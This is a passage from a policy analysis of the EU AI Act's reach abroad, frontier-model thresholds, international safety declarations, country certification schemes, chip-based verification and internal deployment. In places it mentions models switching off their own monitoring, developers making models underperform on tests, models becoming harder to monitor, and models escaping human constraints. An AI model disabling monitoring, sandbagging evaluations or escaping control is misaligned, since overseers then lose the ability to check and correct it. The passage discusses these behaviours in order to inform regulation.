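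The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 30 per cent of turnover, for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million. Withholding documents, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each bring a fine, even if the model is safe.

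### The first requests and the Code of Practice

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about article 55. Mätzler's firm represents foreign developers, so it has seen the process firsthand but has an interest in making compliance look demanding. The requests show that the AI Office is using its powers, but not yet that any developer has changed a model as a result.

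Formal demands from the AI Office may remain uncommon. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these fail. In *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) expected the office to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security.

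Much of the contact so far has concerned the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The voluntary code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out the whole code as acting in good faith. Since then the Commission has been able to enforce all the duties in full. It must also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

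More than 25 companies soon signed the code, according to TechInformed. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest of the code as "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025).

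Meta still has to obey the Act, and its refusal changes only how it must prove compliance. No Chinese developer appears on the list, though that doesn't prove that any refused. Those that offer models in the EU have the same duties as Meta.

The signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect. They show that most leading American developers want to stay in the European market and prefer the easier way to satisfy its regulator. A Brussels effect in Bradford's sense would require them to follow the European rules for customers elsewhere too.

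### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tried to predict the Act's influence outside Europe while it was still a proposal. They published in August, three months before the release of ChatGPT, when the proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread through both companies and other governments.

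Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction about companies depended on how early in development a company would have to split its product into two versions. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the EU requires a notice on the screen, the company can show it only to Europeans. If the EU requires greater accuracy, the company may have to build two systems from an early stage and maintain both, so selling the European version everywhere could be cheaper. They therefore expected rules on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread more easily than rules for products with regional markets, such as credit scoring.

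They expected the strongest effect among large American companies with products that the Act calls high-risk. They estimated that such products made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. The EU has since postponed the rules for these products, so this part of the forecast remains untested. They were less definite about general-purpose models, which they called foundation models. They thought developers might build these to meet European requirements, so that products based on them would comply by default.

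They expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to be the most likely to copy its rules, and China to be more likely to do so than the United States. They thought a "Washington effect" was improbable because the United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU.

### Companies that cite the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation has looked for the Act's influence in what companies disclose about their use of AI. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports the results for 2,973 companies worldwide. The percentages build on one another, so the numbers shrink quickly:

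| | Share | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole sample** | | 2,973 |
| **Have a formal AI governance framework** | 13% of the sample | 386 |
| **Refer to the AI Act** | 53% of those with a framework | 205 |
| **Have headquarters outside the EU** | 47% of those that refer to the Act | 96 |

The foundation described the 47 per cent as evidence of a Brussels effect, but one that was "not yet broad-based". The 96 companies are about 3 per cent of the sample. About 35 per cent of them are American, and nearly 40 per cent are information technology firms.

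The data don't establish Hajdari's claim that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. An American company with customers in Frankfurt may come under the Act, so it has good reason to mention the Act in its reports. Only companies that apply the rules where the law doesn't require them to would be evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, and the figures don't separate these companies from the rest.

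The data also measure what companies write, not what they do. Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on having an AI plan, board oversight and openness about data, perhaps because many are large multinationals with staff to write such documents. But only 12.4 per cent of all companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it.

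Unlike the study of websites after the GDPR, the foundation's figures don't compare conduct before and after the law, or companies inside and outside its reach. They also come from companies in many industries, and most of those companies use AI but don't build frontier models.

### What frontier developers do differently

Some benefits of the Act reach people outside Europe whether or not a developer intends it. A songwriter in Nairobi can read the public summary of a model's training content. Retraining a model for safety helps all its users, and better protection against theft of the weights helps everyone a thief might harm. Other duties help mainly the EU. The technical documentation goes to European regulators under confidentiality rules, and the Act does not require developers to send incident reports to the Kenyan government.

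It is harder to show that the Act caused any of the safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for managing catastrophic risks in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The Code of Practice allowed a regulator to ask about much of this existing practice. This may stop a developer from quietly dropping a promise, which would be valuable, but that is different from causing the developer to start the work.

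California has also required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, so a framework published today could be a response to California's law, to the EU's or to neither. Clearer evidence of the EU's influence would be something that only European law requires, such as a policy for complying with EU copyright law, or a change that companies made before August 2025 to prepare for the Act.

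One possible example is Anthropic's agreement to give the EU access to its Mythos model. The Next Web reports that the EU had asked for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, less than two months before the AI Office could have demanded access under threat of a fine. The prospect of that power may have helped, but Anthropic could also have agreed for other reasons. The delay suggests that the size of the European market alone was not enough to get quick access.

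Developers have also responded to European law by withholding products from Europe or releasing them there later. In September 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, but the licence gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU almost three months later. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until April 2025.

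These cases provide little evidence about the AI Act, because all of them began before its duties for general-purpose models applied. Apple blamed EU competition rules that govern digital platforms, and Meta's main difficulty was whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' posts. The cases do show that companies can easily divide a frontier model's release between markets, in Bradford's terms, even if the model itself is hard to divide. None of the three companies needed to train a separate European model. They changed a licence or a release date, which costs far less, and customers elsewhere got the product without any European protections.

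Companies that want European revenue usually withhold products only temporarily. A permanent withdrawal by a leading developer would be much stronger evidence against the EU's market power than a delay.

### Governments that copied the Act and governments that did not

CEPA, a research institute in Washington, found few governments following the EU's approach in an analysis that appears to date from 2025. Some of the laws have moved on since then:

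| | What the government did | Similarity to the Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Norway** | Began incorporating the Act into its own law | Very close |
| **Peru** | Passed two AI laws | Close on paper, but with doubtful oversight |
| **Brazil** | Senate passed a bill with risk categories in late 2024 | Fairly close, with weaker high-risk rules after industry objections |
| **Canada** | Proposed a similar bill in 2022, which lapsed in January 2025 | Fairly close |
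| **South Korea** | Passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 | Similar language, lighter duties |
| **Japan** | Passed a law to promote AI in May 2025 | Slight, with no fines |
| **Switzerland** | Chose to amend existing laws | Slight |

Norway is a special case because it belongs to the EU's single market without being an EU member, and has agreed to adopt most of the market's rules. Its decision reflects that agreement more than the appeal of the AI Act.

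South Korea borrowed the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency, but a developer of a "high-impact" system doesn't need an outside audit before launch. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, which would be trivial for a large developer. Korea seems to have followed the EU more closely in how it regulates foreign companies. Its act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users and requires larger foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country.

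Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA suggests this is because it is complicated, came before international talks on AI had settled much, and puts heavy costs on companies before they can sell a product. CEPA writes that start-ups must pay auditors before they launch, but Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, explain that providers of high-risk systems usually assess their own compliance and only sometimes need an outside assessor.

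Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, separates the obstacles to the Act's global influence into friction and resistance. Friction occurs when a government wants to copy the Act but lacks the lawyers and engineers to apply it, or when other countries' rules are stricter on some point, so compliance in Europe isn't enough. Resistance is deliberate, as when companies lobby against a rule they find burdensome or governments prefer a law of their own. In *The EU AI Act in a global perspective* (2026), Almada concludes that the Act is unlikely to become a "gold standard", because for most countries copying it would be neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with local concerns.

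From 2028, a developer that satisfies the EU's AI Office will still have to hire an auditor to comply with Illinois law. Each law is stricter than the other in some ways, so complying with one doesn't guarantee compliance with the other.

Almada and Radu also question whether copying the Act would be a success, because it treats AI as a product whose danger officials can estimate from the likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that this method can miss violations of fundamental rights, especially when many small harms add up, and that countries copying the Act will copy this weakness. The objection is stronger for software that screens job applicants than for frontier models, where the main fear is a large accident or attack. But a government that copied article 55 without employing people who can test models would have a similar problem, because its law would look like the EU's but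 protect its citizens much less.

Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast was partly right about governments. Brazil and Canada drafted similar laws, and Congress has not passed rules as strict as the EU's. But China has largely developed its own approach, as Almada notes, and American lawyers saw European influence in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state later postponed. For frontier models, the rules that spread most clearly within the United States came from California. Siegmann and Anderljung had allowed for such a "California effect", but they expected California's rules to influence the federal government rather than other states.

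Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives a better description of what has happened. Crum expects governments that face the same uncertain technology to watch one another, borrow what seems to work and keep control of their own laws. In this view, the EU is one influential participant that also learns from others. The similar duties in California and the EU fit this description because both drew on the same company frameworks and the same discussions among researchers. California legislators proposed a law on frontier models in February 2024, before the EU formally adopted its Act, so influence could have run in both directions.

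Crum argues that a Brussels effect is less likely partly because the AI market may be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. That may be true of AI products in general, but the argument is less convincing for frontier models, because only a few companies build them and the EU can deal with each one directly.

If governments mainly learn from one another, the AI Office's influence abroad will depend on what its inspections find. A regulator that has examined a model's weights and tried to make the model misbehave will know things that officials in South Korea or California need to know. The Act's confidentiality rules currently restrict how much of this the Office can share with them.

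## Whether a minimum standard for frontier models can be written, agreed and checked

California, New York and the EU require similar safety plans and accident reports from frontier developers, but each could repeal its law without breaking a promise to the others. A treaty with a minimum standard would create such a promise. Its text would have to be specific enough for other governments to notice a breach, and the countries where developers work would have to sign it.

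### Which models to cover

Legislators base their thresholds on the number of operations used in training partly because a developer can estimate that number before training starts. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives 10^24 as an example of a threshold for a licensing rule, which is a hundredth of California's.

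Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California counts operations as Kaplan does, some of the year's most capable models fall below its threshold. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training computation had typically been too high, so a regulator can't rely on them either.

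Thresholds also become outdated quickly. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better methods were making training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train this year would take about 1.7 × 10^24 next year and 2.8 × 10^23 the year after, so a developer could match today's regulated models while staying well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. As chips get cheaper, more companies will also cross that threshold with models far behind the frontier, and examiners will have to spend time on them. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficiently trained models, but it would also add to the number of weaker models that examiners have to review.

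The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A treaty committee would need similar powers. Governments might be reluctant to grant them, because each change would determine whose companies faced the heavier duties.

Another option is to use computation only as a first screen. Every developer that trained a model with more than 10^24 operations would run a short set of standard tests, and the full duties would apply only to models that scored above a certain level. This would catch a capable model that was cheap to train and exempt a large but outdated one. Developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, so examiners would have to repeat some of them.

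### Duties to act and limits on harm

A minimum standard can tell developers what steps to take, or it can set limits on what their models may do. Lawyers call these process duties and outcome limits. For frontier models, they might look like this:

| | Process duty | Outcome limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Have outside experts test the model before release | No release if the model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon |
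| **Security** | Adopt a security plan and have it audited yearly | Hired attackers of a stated skill fail to copy the weights |
| **Shutdown** | Name the staff responsible and rehearse the procedure | Staff stop every copy under the developer's control within an hour |
| **Accidents** | Report serious ones within 15 days | None, since a cap on accidents would discourage reports |

Process duties are easier to agree on and check than outcome limits. An inspector can see whether a report arrived on the fifteenth day, and the duty to report doesn't become obsolete when a new model comes out. But a developer can take every required step and still release a dangerous model. An outcome limit makes that less likely, provided examiners can measure the outcome.

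Confirming that a failure is rare takes many tests. Suppose the standard forbids the release of any model that switches off its own monitoring more than once in 10,000 tasks. If an examiner runs 10,000 tasks, a model that averages exactly one failure per 10,000 tasks would still have a 37 per cent chance of showing none. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent would take about 30,000 tasks. For a limit of one in a million, it would take about 3 million.

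Even then, the result is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as with customers. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Governments also have to decide how much risk to accept, which is a political judgement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in how Britain deals with the dangers of AI. The first is that nobody has defined the harms and the acceptable level of risk. The ban on unreasonably risky models that New York dropped from its act would have been an outcome limit.

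A first agreement would therefore work better if it consisted mostly of process duties and set outcome limits only where a test gives a clear answer. A shutdown drill is a good candidate, because the developer either stops the model in time or doesn't. Security is another candidate, since RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of protection for model weights in 2024, from stopping amateurs to stopping the best-equipped states. A treaty could require one of these levels and let engineers choose the locks and software.

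### Who would draft the tests

Ten governments already have a forum for comparing tests. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members of this network of public testing bodies as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network, which does not include China, finished its first joint guidance in July 2026.

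In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. It said it hoped to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but was not seeking to mandate requirements. The institute can write the contents of an annex, but governments would still have to make the annex binding.

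Developers may write the first minimum standard. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a plan for an authority modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Companies know their own models best and could revise a test in weeks, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass. Trager and colleagues warn that industries often capture standards bodies, and point to the Forest Stewardship Council for a partial remedy. Its assembly has separate environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so timber companies can't outvote everyone else.

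### The Call for Control

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, had signed it by 21 September, along with the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 20. Komaitis (2026) reports in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October.

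The signatories made three non-binding requests. They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

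Although the text uses the word "mandatory", its request is addressed to companies, and no signatory promised to pass a law requiring testing. The thresholds are also unspecified, so governments that disagree about when a model becomes dangerous could all sign.

### The Paris Declaration

Some of the same governments went further in Paris on 9 November, and companies also signed. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and Britain. The nine companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A press report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), lists only six of these governments and adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did China or the United States, although the American treasury secretary,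 Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

The declaration is a diplomatic statement with no penalties or deadlines, and some of its promises are worded more strongly than others. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment is fairly specific, and an inspector could test it. Developers also commit to support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A developer that already lets outsiders test its models could keep that promise without changing anything, and one that doesn't could argue that testing was inappropriate.

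Signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This works more like national treatment than a minimum standard, because if a country's authorities have established no standard, a developer there has nothing to comply with. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters, didn't sign.

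Governments also promised to offer secure channels for employees who want to report systemic risks, and all the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. They were more cautious about incidents, recognising the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair, though a common format for test results would make a later treaty easier to write.

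### The Manchester Compact

In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had already announced in September that Britain would use the presidency to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. He said that Britain's expertise and its relationships with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact.

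The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails. Paraphrased, they are:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

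The compact has no text yet, so nobody has signed it. The second and third guardrails could become process duties without much difficulty. The first sets a limit on outcomes, and no developer can yet show that every model meets it. The fourth is too broad to test.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. It appears to have published none by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the compact will contain numbers, tests or only principles.

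Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain still has no AI safety law and that Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight. A government without a testing law can still propose one to other governments, but they may wonder why it hasn't passed one itself first.

Burnham's government has had more success with voluntary promises and small partnerships. In October Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In December several developers accepted ten principles for responsible development, the Dumfries House Principles, after talks that began at a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Google and Nvidia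 among them, neither of which had signed in Paris. Companies seem more willing to accept a list of principles than a declaration that also commits them to shutdown mechanisms and outside scrutiny.

### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China has not signed. Signing alone does not bind a country to the treaty's duties. The treaty needed five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to take effect, and it had not reached that number a year after opening for signature.

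Ratifying the convention would not by itself create a safety standard for frontier models. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and applies mainly to public authorities and companies that act for them. Each country decides how to deal with other private developers. The treaty sets no computation threshold and prescribes no test, and governments can leave out activities that protect national security. As its history shows, even a treaty with flexible duties and many willing signatories can take years to bind anyone.

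| | Legal force | Support | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call for Control** | None | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch, later over 30 countries | United States, China, Britain and France at launch |
| **Paris Declaration** | None | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| **Manchester Compact** | None, still a proposal | Proposed by Britain | A text |
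| **Council of Europe convention** | Binding on countries that ratify, once in force | Signed by the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, among others | China |

Independent evaluation and incident reporting appear in the first three of these initiatives. Governments that want a treaty could begin with these, because they have already publicly endorsed both.

### Washington and Beijing

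A standard without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it is meant to cover. Krasodomski, of the London think tank Chatham House, argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain's plan needs the support of both countries. The G20 normally works by consensus, so either could block a compact there.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. The EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping that a weakened President Trump will be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time.

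Congress can't join a treaty on its own, because the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A Democratic Congress could still hold hearings, pay for testing and pass a domestic bill, though Trump could veto it. If the bill became law, the United States might already meet a modest international standard by the time it was asked to sign one.

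China's position has moved towards stricter rules at home. On 3 November its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life. The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Writing its own standards gives China something to negotiate with, although neither statement was an offer to accept foreign inspectors.

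The Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress may be politically possible only in a crisis, when inaction becomes too damaging. Shipping offers some support for this, because governments made a planned agreement on crews' working conditions much broader after the *Amoco Cadiz* oil spill. But they could draw up that agreement quickly because most of the safety treaties already existed. The equivalent for AI would be a list of tests and a reporting form completed before an accident.

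### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose checking and enforcing a minimum standard through a new International AI Organization, which would certify countries rather than send inspectors into every company. A developer in Toronto, for example, would answer to a Canadian regulator, and the organisation would judge whether that regulator was doing its job.

The scheme would work in five steps:

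1. A group of governments creates the organisation and agrees on minimum standards.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. A developer that plans a model above the computation threshold tells its national regulator in advance about the data, the training method and the chips. The developer or outside experts then evaluate the model's risks.
3. The organisation examines the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and grants or refuses a certificate.
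4. Certified countries refuse imports of AI products from uncertified ones, and refuse to sell them advanced chips and models.
5. After a transition period, a country has to apply these trade bans itself in order to keep its certificate.

The fifth step addresses the weakness in the two-country game, where a lax country had no reason to punish a lax neighbour. Governments usually need political will to impose a penalty, but under this scheme the bans would already be in each country's law. A government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

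The third step protects trade secrets. Governments with leading developers worry that foreign inspectors would copy what they saw. Under certification, only the national regulator has to see the model. A country with too few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

### Planes, ships and money

Civil aviation works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets safety standards, and the American aviation regulator checks whether other countries apply them. In May 2021 the American regulator decided that Mexico's regulator was not applying them. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, regardless of how well each airline maintained its planes. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet the international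 minimum.

In shipping, governments agree on treaties through another United Nations agency, the International Maritime Organization, and some of its rules require members to write enforcement into domestic law. Port authorities also inspect foreign ships, so they don't rely only on a ship's home country to enforce the rules. AI certification would lack this second check unless importing countries also tested models themselves.

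The third pattern comes from the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, a body set up by the G7 in 1989, publishes a grey list and a black list of countries with weak controls. It assesses both laws and 11 practical results, such as whether authorities prosecute money launderers. Banks become more careful with customers from a listed country, which makes business there slower and more expensive. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and passed new laws to get off it. For AI, judging results would avoid the problem in the Chinese copyright case, where a government could satisfy a treaty with powers its officials never used.

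Some general evidence suggests that trade measures make treaties work better. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had not produced their intended effects and that those linked to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. But governments may attach trade rules to subjects on which they already agree, so the rules may explain only part of that success.

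### Where certification would struggle

The proposal would bar goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. This would be hard to enforce because software, unlike a plane or a ship, crosses borders without passing customs officers who could stop it. In 2023 the ban might have covered a small number of products. Now a shirt, a bank loan and a drug could all have been made with the help of a model trained in an uncertified country, and customs forms would not show it. A ban only on selling access to the model itself would be narrower and much easier to enforce.

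A country's certificate also doesn't distinguish between careful and careless developers. If Malaysia passed a testing law but never hired examiners, it would lose its certificate, and a careful Malaysian developer would lose its foreign customers along with the careless ones. The developer might then press its government to hire examiners, which is partly the purpose of withdrawing the certificate. A careless developer in Canada, meanwhile, could sell everywhere until someone noticed that the Canadian regulator had missed it.

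If the standards required every regulator to have a legal right of access to companies' models, Britain, which is proposing the Manchester Compact, would have to change its own law before it could get a certificate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Commons committee lists the same gap.

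Control of the organisation would be contentious too, because its certificates could open or close large markets and governments could use them against rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest a board with members from countries with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civic groups. Weighted votes or permanent seats could persuade powerful countries to join, but would make the board somewhat less fair. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in atomic technology.

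### Checking the chips

Inspectors still need a way to tell whether a developer or a regulator is lying. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups say that Europe's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computation and test results.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how models are trained. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep notes on how it trained each model. An inspector could take a sample of chips, read the records and check whether the declared training run would have produced those weights. Governments would also have to register chip sales so that nobody could stockpile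 chips secretly. Trager and colleagues likewise suggest a register of who owns advanced chips, with a unique number for each chip.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has a million chips and a developer secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a banned training run. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 10,000 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If better methods let the developer do the same work with a sixth as many chips, inspectors would need a sample of about 1,800 for the same confidence. More efficient training therefore makes cheating harder to detect and thresholds obsolete.

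Checking chip records has other limits. Millions of chips already in use don't keep them, and a government that wanted to cheat might alter the chips that do. The records could confirm how a developer trained a model and how much computation it used, but examiners would still have to test the model to learn whether it was dangerous. Chip records are best suited to finding undeclared training runs, so that inspectors know a model exists and can demand access to it.

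### When a member leaves

Certification gives countries a reason to stay only while enough valuable markets belong to the scheme. Suppose access to members' markets and chips is worth 5 points to Malaysia and complying with the standards costs it 4, so it gains 1 by staying. If 3 of the 5 points come from the United States and the United States leaves, access is worth only 2, and Malaysia does better to leave too. Its departure makes membership less valuable for the next country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could start such a cascade. The scheme might then collapse or survive only in a weaker version without compulsory trade bans.

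A country can also leave an agreement and keep what it gained as a member. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. An AI agreement that rewarded members with chips would have a similar problem, because the chips would be hard to recover from a country that withdrew.

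Rented computing power would be a safer reward than chips, since the owner can cut off a country the day it leaves the agreement. The agreement could also require a year's notice of withdrawal and keep its duties in force for any model trained while the developer's country was a member. These terms would give other members time to respond and give governments less reason to join for the chips and leave once they arrived, though they would not stop a determined government.

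### A network or an overseer

Komaitis agrees with the Call for Control about testing and common standards but doubts the need for a new global institution. Too few public bodies can test a frontier model, so governments depend on developers for the evidence needed to regulate them. A new global institution would not fix that shortage. Komaitis would rather build expertise in many countries and connect it.

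The template is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and regional registries distribute the numbers that identify connected networks. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams. In 1990 they created a forum for the teams to share what they learned. For AI, a laboratory in Nairobi might find failures in local languages that an American tester would miss. Testers in London could then repeat the work if both used the same methods. Komaitis would accredit laboratories that can protect sensitive information and give them controlled access to models.

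The main objection is that internet standards largely enforce themselves. A network that ignores them can't exchange data with the others, so its owner has an immediate reason to comply. A developer that skips a safety test has no such incentive, because its model works just as well without one. Emergency teams also act mostly after something has gone wrong, while a safety test has to come before release. A network of laboratories has little to test if developers refuse them access, and even the British institute, which is among the best-equipped of these bodies, has to rely on companies' goodwill.

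Komaitis acknowledges that AI is much more concentrated than the internet. That weakens the analogy, because a central inspector would have few developers to watch. But the inspector would also rely on those same few companies for access and staff, which adds to the worry about dependence.

The proposals conflict less than Komaitis's title suggests. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to national regulators and give the central organisation the narrower job of deciding which regulators other countries can trust. The existing network of institutes could test the models, and national laws could require developers to give the institutes access. Britain and Canada could try this first by accepting each other's test results, once Britain had given its institute the legal power to demand access to a model.

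## How each approach handles AI kept in-house, released openly or copied

The draft clauses work best when a developer trains a model and sells access to it. But a developer can also keep a model for its own use, publish the weights for anyone to download, or train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Each case changes which government can act and whether it can act before harm occurs.

### Models that never leave the company

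Internal deployment means that a developer uses its own model inside the company without offering it to customers. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A later version of the paper cites an early 2026 estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

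The gap between companies' internal and public models may have widened since. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Such a model can still write the company's software, run its experiments and help train its successor, and it can do damage outside the company if it gets onto the internet.

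If a Canadian developer uses an unreleased model only in Toronto, neither the national-treatment clause nor Japan's GDPR-style clause lets Japan act. Canada could act if it had a suitable law. Only the minimum-standard clause covers this case, because it applies to anyone "developing a frontier model" in a member's territory. Canada would have to enforce the clause's testing and security standards without waiting for a sale.

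California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. Because several leading developers work in California, its officials have authority over models that no foreign customer has used.

A law that applies only at the point of sale could even encourage internal deployment. If Japan required three months of tests before a sale and nobody required any before internal use, a developer might use its best model in-house for longer before selling it. In the two-country game, extraterritorial rules kept business from moving because developers needed the strict country's customers, but a model that speeds up its owner's research is valuable even without customers.

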